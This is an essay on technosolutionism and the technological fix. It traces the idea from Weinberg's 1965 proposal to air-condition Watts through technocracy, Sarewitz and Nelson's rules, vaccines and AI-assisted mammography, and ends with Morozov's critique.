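# Technosolutionism: Treating Social Problems as Missing Technology, and the Critics of That View

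## What the critics claim, and the background to it

Technosolutionism, or solutionism, is the habit of treating social, political and institutional problems as if they persisted because nobody had built the right technology. Critics of Silicon Valley made the word common in the 2010s, and people now apply the term to education software, contact-tracing apps, cryptocurrencies and plans to engineer the climate. The argument behind it is older, and most of that argument came up in an episode from 1965.

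### Air conditioners for Watts

On 11 August 1965 police arrested Marquette Frye, a 21-year-old Black man, for drunk driving on the edge of Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. The struggle during the arrest set off six days of rioting. The King Institute's *Watts Rebellion (Los Angeles)* reports 34 deaths, over 1,000 injuries, nearly 4,000 arrests, and $40 million worth of property destroyed by rioters.

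On 19 August Alvin Weinberg wrote to Donald Hornig, President Johnson's special assistant for science and technology. Weinberg was a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal nuclear research centre in Tennessee. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston 2018) quotes the letter from the archives. Weinberg observed that riots seemed to come at the hottest time of the year. He wondered whether some cheap engineering remedy could make another one less likely for long enough that deeper social changes might take hold. He suggested using anti-poverty money to air-condition slum dwellings, and thought television would help too. Four days later he proposed the idea to John McCone, a former CIA director who was chairing California's inquiry into the riots. He put the price at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings, or about $270 each, and the total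 was roughly equal to the cost of the riot damage.

Weinberg told Hornig that using air conditioners to prevent riots might seem cynical or frivolous. *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), the essay that made the idea of the technological fix famous, lists the air conditioners among some "really fanciful" proposals, next to the happiness pills in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Weinberg still went on to lobby the Johnson administration for air conditioning in low-income housing. The plan to prevent riots this way was never carried out, according to an article in The Conversation.

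Most readers today will think the proposal absurd, though it is less obvious why. They may object that Weinberg misdescribed the problem, that the machines would have failed or crowded out something better, or that the misdescription served someone's interests. Critics of solutionism tend to make all three claims together, but each can be true without the others.

### Misdescription, failure and interest

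Weinberg told Hornig that his scheme went to one of the roots of the trouble, by which he meant personal discomfort. But Gillon (2018) reports that government researchers found that the people most likely to riot shared the experience of having suffered or witnessed police brutality. If that is right, Weinberg's mistake was in problem framing, the choice of what a problem consists of, which came before any engineering and determined what could count as a solution. Cooling flats would relieve the heat but would not address police brutality.

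People can misdescribe a social problem even when the remedy they propose is not a technology. McCone's commission proposed spending on schools, job training centres and an inspector general to investigate complaints against the police, as Time's *The Whys of Watts* reported. Yet its report did not treat police brutality as a root cause of the uprising. According to PBS SoCal's *A Tale of Two Commissions*, the report blamed a small disaffected minority of Black residents, and the police chief, William Parker, had barred his officers from testifying. In an article that the Rustin Center (2025) summarises under the title *The Watts Manifesto and the McCone Report*, the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin charged that the commission had ignored both the political intent of the uprising and the racism that caused it. His complaint has the same form as the one against Weinberg.

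The evidence that air conditioners would have worked is stronger than one might expect. Weinberg relied on a correlation between hot weather and riots in India, which someone had shown him in Ellsworth Huntington's work. Two psychologists, Baron and Ransberger, later used better data, from 102 major American riots between 1967 and 1971, and concluded that riots became more frequent as the temperature rose, but only up to a point. Carlsmith and Anderson (1979), in *Ambient temperature and the occurrence of collective violence*, found an error in this analysis. Extremely hot days are rare, so few riots will fall on them even if each such day is dangerous. When Carlsmith and Anderson instead estimated the probability of a riot on a day of a given temperature, it rose steadily with the heat.

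Later studies also link heat to ordinary violence. In Los Angeles itself, violent crime is 5.7% higher on days above 85°F (29.4°C) than on cooler days, and heat has a stronger effect on crime in low-income neighbourhoods, according to *The Urban Crime and Heat Gradient in High and Low Poverty Areas*. Policing also seems to decrease on the hottest days, so heat may not raise crime only by making people angrier. Mississippi's prisons allow a cleaner test because inmates there cannot leave or cool their cells. *The Causal Effect of Heat on Violence* estimates that daily violent interactions in those prisons rise by 20% on dangerously hot days.

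The closest thing to a test of Weinberg's idea that air conditioning could prevent riots comes from New York. Leah Roberts and colleagues compared shootings in the city's public housing with temperature and electricity use from 2012 to 2017, in a study described in Public Health Post's *Sun's Out, Guns Out*. Shootings rose with the heat, and more steeply in public housing than elsewhere. But on the hottest days, higher electricity use went with significantly fewer shootings. Electricity use is only a proxy for air conditioning, the air conditioners weren't randomly assigned, and the outcome was shootings rather than riots. Still, it would be rash to conclude that Weinberg's scheme could have had no effect.

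A correlation with temperature helps to predict when a riot will break out, but it doesn't explain why one broke out in Watts and not in an equally hot white suburb. President Johnson set up the Kerner Commission after more than 150 riots in 1967. According to Climate Diplomacy's *Heat and Hotheads*, the commission blamed poverty and racial politics and added that summer heat stoked the anger. So a device can do some good even when its promoter misunderstands the problem.

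The reverse happens too. Suppose a housing official describes the problem quite correctly as dangerously hot homes. The machines may still fail, because many elderly, disabled and poor tenants cannot afford to run them. (By 1966 Weinberg had added free electricity to his proposal.)

Critics also say that a device can do harm by crowding out better remedies, even if it works. Watts offers little support for this claim. Nobody installed the air conditioners, yet *25 Years After the Watts Riots*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the commission's proposed social remedies had gone unheeded. A critic who blames a technology for displacing reform needs some evidence that the reform would otherwise have happened. Recent writing about AI has the same gap. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, includes the warning that presenting AI as a panacea can divert investment,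 research and policy attention from other measures. This can happen, but whether it does depends on what other measures were available and how likely they were to be funded.

Weinberg's 1966 essay ends by urging the government to put its laboratories, hardware contractors and engineering universities to work on social problems. He ran one of those laboratories and had been competing for federal money to fund it since the 1940s. By 1967 he was proposing to turn such places into "socio-technical institutes" for solving national problems. He clearly stood to gain, but it is harder to say whether that motivated him. He may simply have found Huntington's correlation striking and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, point out that outsiders can rarely establish a technologist's real motives, and that self-interested people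 sometimes produce social benefits.

Air conditioning illustrates their point. *Air conditioners save thousands of lives every year in the US* (Peseckyte, 2026) reports research finding that home air conditioning prevents over 5,000 heat-related deaths a year in the United States. Manufacturers profit from every unit they sell, yet the description of the problem is right and the device works. A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

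### Two kinds of critic, and the investors they study

Much of the argument about misdescription comes from science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how technologies and societies shape each other. STS scholars examine how a problem gets defined, including who took part, which alternatives were dropped, and whether the definition changed once a particular device was under consideration. In *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, Siffels and Sharon (2024) used Dutch policy documents from April to December 2020 to track what officials said their COVID-19 contact-tracing app was for. The stated purpose changed over those months, while the proposed solution, a smartphone app, stayed the same. In their view, people always construct problems through negotiation and argument, so the useful question is whether they do it with care.

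Political economy is the study of how ownership, investment and political power shape what is produced and who gains. Political economists ask who owns a technology, who pays for it, who loses a public service when a private product arrives, and which remedies are never considered because no one could sell them. The two approaches often overlap, and the same writer may use both, but they require different evidence. A political economist could accept that a device works exactly as its makers promise and still object to who controls it.

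In the case of AI, political economists look most closely at venture capital. This is pooled money that a fund invests in young companies, in the hope that a few will grow enough to repay the whole fund several times over. Since most of the companies will repay little, investors look for ones whose market could become enormous. The claim that a vast social problem needs a new product is therefore also a claim that the product's market is large. It may be true, but investors and founders have a reason to make it that teachers, nurses and police reformers do not share.

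### From technocracy to AI

The idea had an organised following well before Weinberg. In 1919 a group of engineers and social thinkers formed the Technical Alliance in the United States. Its members included the General Electric engineer Charles Steinmetz, the economist Stuart Chase and the social theorist Thorstein Veblen. Its spokesman was Howard Scott, who called himself an engineer, though no one has verified that he trained as one. The group complained of waste and incompetence among industrialists and politicians and wanted to run society on engineering principles.

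*The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) retells a favourite story of Scott's. Passengers used to ride on the outside platforms of crowded streetcars, and some fell off. Laws, policing and public education all failed to stop them. Then engineers built streetcars without platforms, and the problem went away. Sætra and Selinger point out that Scott's version omits that engineers had designed the dangerous platforms in the first place, so what he presented as reckless behaviour was partly bad design.

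The Alliance lasted about two years. During the Depression Scott helped found a Committee on Technocracy at Columbia University, and explained the word as "government by science, social control through the power of technique". Wunsch, reviewing Johnston's later book *Techno-Fixers*, notes that local chapters admitted engineers and their admirers but excluded active politicians. After the Second World War the movement, by then called Technocracy Inc., found new audiences at rallies and road tours, but it had faded by the time Scott died in 1970.

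Johnston found no evidence that Weinberg had read the technocrats when he wrote to Hornig, although Weinberg had met Marion King Hubbert, the geologist who co-founded Technocracy Inc., in 1961 to talk about energy. The technocrats had wanted to replace political leaders, whereas Weinberg wanted federal laboratories to solve problems that other people had identified. In 1966 he offered the laboratories the "technological fix", a device that removes or reduces a social problem without first changing people's attitudes or institutions. He published his essay on the idea in seven periodicals within about a year.

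In 2013 the writer Evgeny Morozov published *To Save Everything, Click Here*, which popularised the term "solutionism" and shifted the argument's focus from government laboratories to private technology companies. He accused these companies of inventing many of the problems they offered to solve.

The promises grew again after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay saying that AI "will save the world", and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that personal AI would be the most transformational tool of our lifetimes. Weinberg had matched particular devices to particular problems, whereas Andreessen claimed that a single technology would improve everything people care about, which is much harder to test. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of how AI executives talk,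 sorts the critics' worries into three groups: oversimplifying problems, neglecting approaches that involve no technology, and accepting the technology uncritically.

### A term of abuse

Hardly anyone calls themselves a solutionist, but Dow Chemical registered "Solutionism" as a trademark and advertised with the slogan "Solutionism: the new optimism", according to World Wide Words' *Solutionism* (2013). The same entry traces the hostile use of the word back at least to 1963, when D. M. Fox criticized experts for insisting that problems have technical solutions even when they arise from conflicts over values and interests. During the Troubles in Northern Ireland, people used it against those who urged simplistic answers to the conflict. Morozov calls his own version "unabashedly pejorative", and a *Daily Telegraph* reviewer complained that his book was full of insults for anyone who disagreed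 with him.

Sætra and Selinger think this has damaged the discussion. They see both "techno-fix" and "techno-solutionism" as dog whistles now, terms that signal the speaker's allegiance but describe very little. They would prefer neutral definitions, so that a critic who applies the label still has to show what is wrong with the proposal. Some critics already write this way. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), on the use of language models in emergencies, lists solutionism as a misconception but concedes in the same passage that technology often helps when the social context supports it.

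If "solutionism" by definition means a technology that misreads a problem and then fails, any technology that succeeds was never solutionism, and no evidence could count against the critics. The accusation is more useful as a set of factual claims that could turn out false, each needing its own evidence. To show that a company has misdescribed a problem, a critic needs to know what causes it. Trials and comparisons with the alternatives help show whether the device fails. To show that the device displaces other measures, a critic needs budgets and some idea of what governments did where nobody offered it. To show that the description serves an interest, a critic needs records of who paid for it and who profited, though even complete records would leave open whether the description is true.

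## The technological fix, and when it works

Alvin Weinberg thought the chief merit of a device could be that it leaves the causes of a problem untouched, which critics often complain about. In his 1966 essay, he took up a remark by Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner who was then attacking American carmakers over safety, and asked how far technology could remedy social problems "without first having to remove the causes".

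### Weinberg's argument

According to Weinberg, a social problem exists because many people individually behave in ways that society finds unacceptable, such as having too many children, driving carelessly or wasting water. Solving it means persuading many of them to act differently, often against their immediate interest. Weinberg called anyone who attempts this a "social engineer", whether they use a law, a sermon or a school lesson, and he considered the work slow and frustrating.

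Technical projects need far fewer decisions than social ones. Weinberg thought that once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, it was comparatively simple to mobilise the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), a New York lecture that was an earlier version of the essay, gives a second reason, which is that people can easily tell whether a technical project has succeeded. A hydrogen bomb "either goes off or it doesn't", but nobody can say when a country has renewed its cities enough.

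Weinberg concluded from these two observations that governments should look for devices that make the change of behaviour unnecessary. Failing that, a device may shrink the problem until ordinary politics can deal with it. This second possibility is important to his case because it means that even a partial or temporary fix can be worth having. It gives a society time, as he had hoped air conditioners would in Watts, to change gradually instead of through violent revolution.

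Weinberg's definition is the weakest part of his argument. Plenty of social problems come from decisions that a few people make, such as a police department's rules on the use of force or a landlord's refusal to repair the plumbing. Changing those through a city council might require no more people to agree than Roosevelt needed to start the Manhattan Project. Weinberg also conflated the number of people who must agree to build a device with the number who must agree to use it. Unlike the atomic bomb, a contraceptive needs millions of willing users.

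In the essay, he doubted that Americans would have worried nearly as much about a future energy shortage if they had not already had nuclear power as the answer to it. He counted this as a benefit of technology, since a neat solution helps people focus on a problem. Critics of solutionism object to this same sequence, in which the solution comes first and the problem afterwards.

The sociologist Beverly Silver and the geographer David Harvey use "technological fix" in a different sense, to mean new machinery that employers bring in to get around labour unrest or restore falling profits. An article published by Resilience gives an example from the historian David Noble. American manufacturers adopted numerically controlled machine tools in the mid-20th century despite widespread inefficiencies, because the machines moved knowledge and control from the shop floor to engineers and managers.

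### What became of his examples

Weinberg described some devices already in use and others he expected soon. Sixty years later, most of them can be checked.

Weinberg credited the hydrogen bomb with coming nearest to a quick fix for war. Religious teachers had been asking people to be good for centuries, with poor results, while the bomb gave leaders a strong personal reason to avoid a large war. No two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war since, and late in life Weinberg felt vindicated. In a passage that Johnston quotes, he wrote that the bomb had made the end of the Cold War possible. But nobody knows what the superpowers would have done without it, and near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis suggest that luck played some part. Newberry, in the encyclopedia entry *Technological Fix*, reports a further worry that relying on the bomb weakens people's resolve to settle the underlying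 conflicts. The bomb also did not stop smaller wars, and Weinberg admitted that his claim must sound hollow while American troops were fighting in Vietnam.

He thought the intrauterine device (IUD) was probably the most important new fix. A woman on the contraceptive pill must stay motivated every day, but she has to accept an IUD only once. According to his lecture, India's government was contributing five million IUDs a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million. He noted that some economists favoured paying women a flat fee to accept an IUD.

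The Indian programme fell far short of this. Many women had the devices removed because of bleeding and pain, clinics offered little follow-up care, and the government soon turned to sterilisation, which officials forced on large numbers of men during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977. Indian families eventually became much smaller, but the IUD contributed little to that, and annual births never came near 13 million. Johnston observes that an IUD, unlike the pill, always involves a medical authority, and suggests that such fixes may work best when they shift power from the recipients to the experts. This is a drawback of Weinberg's method, since a device that requires less motivation from users can also give them less control.

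His case for nuclear desalination rested on the low price of energy he expected from very large reactors, 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Distilling a thousand gallons of fresh water from the sea takes at least 3 kilowatt-hours, or about half a cent of energy at that price. Los Angeles was paying 20 to 25 cents per thousand gallons, which left about 19 cents to cover the stills, the pipes, the staff and the energy that any real plant wastes. He expected the first big plant to supply Los Angeles with 150 million gallons a day at 22 cents per thousand, and predicted that "huge dual-purpose" plants, producing both water and electricity, would appear on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years.

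The sponsors of the Los Angeles plant abandoned plans to build it in 1968 as the estimated cost rose. Weinberg had meanwhile expanded the idea into "agro-industrial complexes", in which giant reactors would power irrigation, fertiliser factories and heavy industry, but Johnston reports that the Johnson administration did not pursue them. The planner Richard Meier, who had proposed technical remedies for poverty a decade before Weinberg, warned that similar schemes had been "dismal failures" because their designers ignored settlement, customs, marketing and management. Desalination did prove to be a way round water shortages, as Weinberg had expected. Israel and the Gulf states now depend on it heavily, though their plants run mostly without the reactors he proposed.

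Safer cars are his best example. He took from Nader the idea that redesigning the car would cut deaths faster and more reliably than teaching people to drive well. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and American deaths per mile driven have since fallen by roughly three quarters, though better roads, better emergency medicine and stricter drink-driving laws also contributed. American cars had to have seat belts from 1968, yet in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. Use rose sharply after states began to make it compulsory in 1984. Seat belts saved lives, but legislators had to require drivers to wear them as well as requiring manufacturers to install them.

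A year after the essay, Weinberg proposed another fix, cigarette filters, in letters that Johnston found. He thought filters were self-evidently easier than persuading people to give up smoking. They were, but they did not make smoking safe, partly because smokers drew harder on filtered cigarettes to get the same nicotine. Taxes, smoking bans, health warnings and a change in manners did much more. Over four in ten American adults smoked in the mid-1960s and about one in nine does today, the kind of mass change in behaviour that Weinberg regarded as nearly hopeless.

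### "Incomplete and metastable"

Weinberg anticipated some of this. He conceded that technological solutions to social problems tend to be "incomplete and metastable", and to replace one social problem with another. In physics, a metastable state lasts only until something disturbs it enough. His example was the peace that rested on the hydrogen bomb. An aggressor who struck first still had a great advantage, and the peace could last in the long run only if the gap between rich and poor nations closed.

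He answered each of these defects with more technology. He proposed shelters and other civil defence to reduce the advantage of striking first, and nuclear desalination to help poor countries feed themselves. He estimated that $4 billion a year would pay for enough desalination plants to feed ten million additional people annually. In a 1975 passage that Johnston quotes, the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer complained that Weinberg had to concentrate on problems that earlier technological fixes had caused. They considered safer cars and the polio vaccine sensible because these served values people already held, but they thought poverty was far harder to solve than he supposed.

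Weinberg replied that social remedies have unforeseen side effects too, and that they have gone wrong more often than technical ones because they get to the heart of the matter. A measure that reaches deep into how people live has more ways to do damage. In speeches to engineering graduates, he gave Marx's system as an example and pointed to the strains on the American Constitution, which he called a social fix on a grand scale. These are anecdotes, and it is just as easy to list social remedies that worked, such as compulsory schooling. But they are a reason not to compare an actual device, with all its faults, to a reform that nobody has tried, as critics tend to do.

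Weinberg ends the essay with a larger concession. He grants that his opponents were right on the main point, and that technology "will never replace social engineering" but only give reformers more options. He had been much bolder in private the year before, when he asked a colleague whether technology might make social science obsolete. Johnston notes that Weinberg's definition shifted in this way throughout his career. Sometimes a fix gave reformers more time, and sometimes it made reform unnecessary. He made bolder claims to engineers than to social scientists.

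Weinberg's experience with nuclear power made him more doubtful of technological fixes. He lost the directorship of Oak Ridge in 1973 after publicly criticising reactor safety, and he later regretted doing so little there about nuclear waste. By then he was proposing to put reactors in remote, guarded "nuclear parks" under a permanent "priesthood" of specialists. A technology that was supposed to spare society from changing now required a new institution that would have to last for centuries. In 1988 he wrote that the history of nuclear power seemed to support a growing view that risky technology and liberal democracy do not go together.

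### Shortcuts to social change

Weinberg mostly argued from examples. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave a more careful defence in 1968, using the case of street lighting, which critics dismissed because it treated a symptom of crime and merely sent criminals elsewhere. Etzioni answered that nobody knew where the criminals went, only that the symptom had lessened. He added, in a line that Newberry quotes, that society often has to choose "between treatment of symptoms and no treatment at all".

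His first point can also be used against him, because if nobody knows where the criminals went, nobody knows whether there was less crime overall. His second point is stronger, but it is a factual claim that could be wrong in any given case. It holds where reform is politically out of reach or no one knows how to bring it about, but not where a workable reform is available and the device gives politicians an excuse to drop it.

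In *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change*, Etzioni and Remp (1973) evaluated methadone to control heroin addiction, the drug Antabuse for alcoholism, the breath analyser for road safety, and gun control for crime. They were looking for measures that would need neither large new resources nor much planning.

Methadone, Antabuse, the breath analyser and gun control leave very different amounts of work for people to do. Methadone is itself an opioid, so patients can stop using heroin without first losing their craving for opioids, although they must keep going back to a clinic. Antabuse makes people violently ill if they drink alcohol while taking it, so someone who wants to drink can stop taking the pills. The drinker has to decide again every morning, and Weinberg hoped the IUD would remove that kind of repeated decision. Later research fits this difference, finding that methadone keeps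 patients in treatment and lowers their risk of death, while Antabuse does little for people who take it unsupervised. A breath analyser changes nothing until a police officer uses it and a court acts on the result. Gun control is a law, and it counts as a technological shortcut only in the sense that it targets the supply of a device rather than the motives of the person who might use it.

It seems easier to judge whether a remedy will work from how much of it the device itself carries out than from the label "technological", which is little help.

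### The moon and the ghetto

In the 1970s the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not improve the lives of people in its ghettos. Weinberg would have said that the moon landing needed one president's decision, while improving the ghettos needed millions of people to change. Nelson attributed part of the contrast to politics and social structure, but much of it to the uneven growth of knowledge, an explanation that *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation* (Yaqub, 2015) follows. In some fields people can try something, see quickly whether it helped, and keep what works. Engineers can crash a car with a dummy in the driving seat, or test a wing in a wind tunnel before anyone flies, but nobody has an equivalent way to test changes to a neighbourhood.

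On this view, a problem isn't hard simply because it is social. Some purely technical problems will resist decades of generous funding if researchers have no good way to learn from their mistakes, and some social problems may become easier if somebody finds a way to learn from mistakes there too.

Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, turned the idea into three rules in *Nature* in December 2008. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* lists them. Throughout, they compare vaccines, which have greatly reduced disease, with the teaching of reading, where they claim a century of research and many competing methods have produced no compelling evidence of improvement.

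The first rule is that the technology must largely embody "the cause-effect relationship connecting problem to solution". A vaccine contains nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even within a health system that Sarewitz and Nelson call notoriously dysfunctional. No reading scheme contains what makes a child learn to read. Hill writes in *three rules for technological fixes* that vaccines work everywhere, while the best way to teach reading depends heavily on the context.

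The second rule is that people must be able to judge the effects by "relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria". Parents, doctors, insurers, schools and manufacturers have very different interests, but they can act together on vaccines because they can all see whether children get measles. Polio vaccination had similarly clear results in the United States, where a bad year in the early 1950s brought almost 58,000 cases and more than 3,000 deaths, and by 2000 there were none.

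The third rule is that research is most likely to solve a social problem when it improves "a standardized technical core that already exists". Vaccine researchers have had such a core for over two centuries. The rule poses a problem for anyone who says that a social problem persists for want of a technology, because they are by definition describing a case without a core. When a problem does not meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson advise governments to fund research as a long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure, and not to advertise it as a solution.

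The rules have limits. Many reading researchers would dispute the verdict on their field, since trials have fairly consistently favoured systematic phonics (teaching children which letters stand for which sounds) for beginners. But a phonics programme still depends on a teacher, a timetable and a school budget, and ASU News reports Sarewitz and Nelson's view that improvement becomes much harder when knowledge has to work through training, incentives and organisations. The third rule also can't account for the first vaccine, which had no earlier core to improve on and came, as they acknowledge, from trial and error guided by folk wisdom. The rule helps to predict where more research will soon produce results, but not where someone will discover something new by chance.

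A fix that meets all three rules may still disappoint people who wanted society to change. Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* quotes Sarewitz and Nelson's warning that technological fixes offer no "path to moral absolution". Such fixes succeed partly because they let people with different values go on living as they did. Pielke's example is contraception, which some people see as the solution to unwanted pregnancy and others as a licence for immorality. More research on contraceptives won't settle that disagreement, because the two sides don't agree on what the problem is.

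### Why some diseases have no vaccine

Vaccines may be the model of a good fix, but researchers have failed to develop them for many diseases. Economists tend to blame weak markets, and others blame neglect of the poor. Yaqub accepts that both matter but points out that neither explains the lack of an HIV vaccine. Such a vaccine would have a lucrative market and a high public profile, and researchers were spending almost $1 billion a year on it when he wrote. In the mid-1980s the US health secretary had expected one within two years.

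Yaqub's explanation applies Nelson's idea about learning to medicine. Researchers can learn by testing candidate vaccines in people, if the disease is mild enough for that to be safe, or in animals, if some animal gets a disease similar enough to the human one. Neither is possible with HIV. The body does not clear the virus, so a botched vaccine could infect a healthy volunteer for life. Most vaccine designers begin by copying the immunity of people who have recovered, but almost nobody recovers from HIV. The virus also mutates so fast that six years after infection it can vary as much within one patient as influenza does in a worldwide outbreak. Chimpanzees can catch HIV but don't develop AIDS, and monkeys need a related or specially engineered virus, so the results may not carry over to humans.

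Because of these obstacles, researchers turned to vaccines that contain only fragments of the virus, which are safer but weaker. A weak vaccine is also more expensive to test, because only a very large trial can detect a small effect. In 2007 investigators stopped one trial when more people became infected in the vaccine group than in the placebo group. In 2009 investigators reported a limited and short-lived benefit from another trial, which had about 16,000 volunteers and cost $119 million. Drug treatment went much better. Desperately ill patients were willing to take toxic early drugs, so doctors could learn directly from treating them, and within a few years combinations of drugs were reducing the virus to undetectable levels.

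To check that HIV was not a special case, Yaqub sorted it and 33 other diseases by the same two conditions. Some of them appear here:

| | Useful animal models | No useful animal models |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe enough to learn in people** | influenza, tetanus, cholera, typhoid | measles, mumps, rubella, chickenpox |
| **Too dangerous to learn in people** | polio, hepatitis B, yellow fever, rabies | HIV/AIDS, malaria, tuberculosis, hepatitis C |

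When he wrote, the diseases in the bottom right-hand cell had no vaccine or only a poor one, while most of the others had good ones. Several exceptions have plausible explanations. Syphilis and chlamydia have usable animal models but no vaccine, probably because antibiotics treat them well. The typhoid vaccine hardly improved for almost a century, presumably because rich countries had cleaned up their water.

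The pattern is striking, but one person made the classification and knew the outcomes in advance. Some placements look generous to the theory. Yaqub treats measles as safe enough for learning in people because patients normally recover, yet Pielke puts measles deaths worldwide in 1963 at more than 2.6 million. Another researcher might have put measles in the bottom right-hand cell, where it would count against the theory. Yaqub calls the work a tentative first step.

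His most useful finding may be that a problem's difficulty can change. Diphtheria, polio and yellow fever all began in the bottom right-hand cell, but each moved to the left after researchers developed better animal models, and each then got a vaccine. The missing technology in these cases was a way of testing vaccines. Isabel Morgan's experiments in the 1940s, for instance, helped make monkeys a reliable test for polio vaccines, even though monkeys do not normally catch the disease.

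Around 2009, vaccines received 64% of the research money for HIV but only 19% for malaria, another disease in the difficult group. Yaqub argues that where vaccine development is so constrained, budgets should give more weight to condoms, needle exchanges, preventive drugs and changes in the conditions of women and sex workers. Some of these are devices and some are reforms, and he sees no reason to choose between them.

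### Reading mammograms with AI

A Swedish trial is a recent test of the rules. Gommers and colleagues reported its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one supported by AI. The software gave each image a risk score, one radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work.

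The AI meets the third rule very well. Mammography is a standardised technique with decades of records, and the software improves one step in it. Sweden already invited women to regular screening and had clinics to treat them, so the developers did not need to create either.

The second rule takes more thought. The detection figure is the share of all cancers in the group that were found by screening rather than by women or their doctors between screenings. It rises if the AI catches a dangerous tumour early, but also if it finds a slow-growing one that would never have caused harm, and treating those does women no good. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings is a better guide, because screening missed them. It was 12% lower with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. That is encouraging, and it shows that the lighter workload did not lead to a large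 increase in missed cancers.

As for the first rule, women want screening to keep them from dying of breast cancer, which depends on surgeons and oncologists as well as detection. The AI does not help women who never attend screening or who live in countries without a screening programme. It is a good fix for the narrow problem of reading images, which the screening system had defined long before the software arrived. That job is much more modest than the ones AI industry leaders usually describe, which is probably why the AI worked.

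### Covid vaccines and the nursing homes

The Covid-19 vaccines are the most famous recent success of this kind, and the rules explain much of that success. Researchers had been working for decades on messenger RNA, the molecule that several of the vaccines use to make the body's own cells produce a viral protein. Most people recover from Covid, so researchers had a natural immunity to copy, and some animals could catch the virus. The obstacles that have prevented an HIV vaccine were all smaller or absent.

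Sarewitz nevertheless warned against drawing general lessons. In *The Vaccine Exception*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in early 2021, he called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar". He compared them with masks, whose benefit depends on the fabric, the fit, the distance between people and how wearers behave. Scientists had studied masks for a century without removing much of the uncertainty. He also stressed that companies made the vaccines with extensive government support, not through the market alone. Through Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid for research, late-stage trials, factories and supply chains, and guaranteed that it would buy the product.

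Even Sarewitz, writing within weeks of the first injections, was a little too optimistic when he described vaccination as giving immunity for years or decades. Protection against infection with Covid faded within months, although protection against severe illness lasted longer and the vaccines prevented millions of deaths. People who caught Covid after vaccination could reasonably wonder whether the vaccine had helped them. Its effect was large but visible mainly in statistics, which made it a weaker case under the second rule than polio vaccination. Uptake in the United States also divided along party lines. Distribution depended on institutions that could make mistakes. Sarewitz mentions that Stanford's medical centre initially put 99% of its medical residents, many of whom were treating Covid patients, behind senior doctors who were not in the vaccine queue.

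Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies, objects to the success story on other grounds. In *The Dangerous Appeal of Tech*, Jasanoff (2021) contrasts US government subsidies to vaccine manufacturers with decades of underinvestment in elder care and nursing homes. Covid killed many nursing-home residents, and understaffed homes had trouble protecting them. A country that had spent more on carers would have needed the vaccine less urgently. Jasanoff made a related point early in the pandemic in *Science Will Not Come on a White Horse With a Solution*, an interview with Arjini for The Nation. Commentators were crediting Germany's low death rate to testing and contact tracing, and she asked what a health system does with the contacts once it has found them.

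This is not a case against the vaccines, because nobody could have rebuilt the care system in time in 2020. Governments that year did face Etzioni's choice between treating the symptom and treating nothing. The subsidies also could not have caused the neglect, which began decades earlier. Jasanoff's criticism is stronger when applied to the years between emergencies. Governments found billions for a device within months, but had not found the money for carers in the preceding decades, when there was plenty of time. Weinberg said that a fix gives governments time for reform, but they decide whether to use it, and he gives them no particular reason to.

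Since then, companies have been offering technology for elder care itself. Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues (2025), in *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People*, describe a growing number of older Americans who need care from a workforce that is underpaid and ranks at the bottom of the health system. Technology appeals to worried families who want to monitor a parent from a distance, and to care homes that cannot hire enough staff. But elder care is a weak candidate for a technological fix under Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule. A sensor can report that an old woman has fallen in her kitchen, but somebody still has to help her up, and there are too few people to do that.

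## Solutionism: Evgeny Morozov's definition and the objections to it

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules help to predict whether a device will work, but Evgeny Morozov worried just as much about devices that do. In a Policy Options excerpt from his 2013 book, he describes solutionism as an ideology that justifies recasting messy social situations either as "neatly defined" problems that a computer can solve or as transparent processes that only need optimising.

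Morozov told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, in the interview *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, that he had been writing "silicon mentality" until he came across "solutionism" while reading about urban planning on a flight from Belarus. Architects and planners used the word to describe a fondness for grand, narrow answers to complicated questions.

### Two complaints

Morozov makes two separate complaints about solutionism, which he distinguished in The Daily Beast's *The Internet Won't Save Us* (2013). One is that technologists tend to pick bad solutions to real problems because they have misdescribed the problems. His example is a smart fork that warns people when they are eating too quickly. The fork reduces obesity to eating speed, which a sensor can measure, and leaves out food advertising and the shops people can reach. This is a claim about causes, so evidence can settle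 it. When Roel Hermans and colleagues tested a vibrating fork in a laboratory in 2017, people ate more slowly but ate no less.

Morozov also objects that many of the things technologists want to fix are not problems. He says that inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity are often "virtues in disguise". Suppose software could catch every politician who contradicts something he said fifteen years ago. Morozov would object even if it worked perfectly, because politicians have to appeal to groups that want different things, and vague promises leave them room to negotiate. Here he wants people to leave the situation alone, whereas with obesity he wants a bigger response than the fork, including reform of the food industry.

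The second complaint is much harder to test, because a critic has to show that a particular friction does some good, and usually nobody has measured that good. For example, no one knows how many compromises in a legislature have depended on vague promises.

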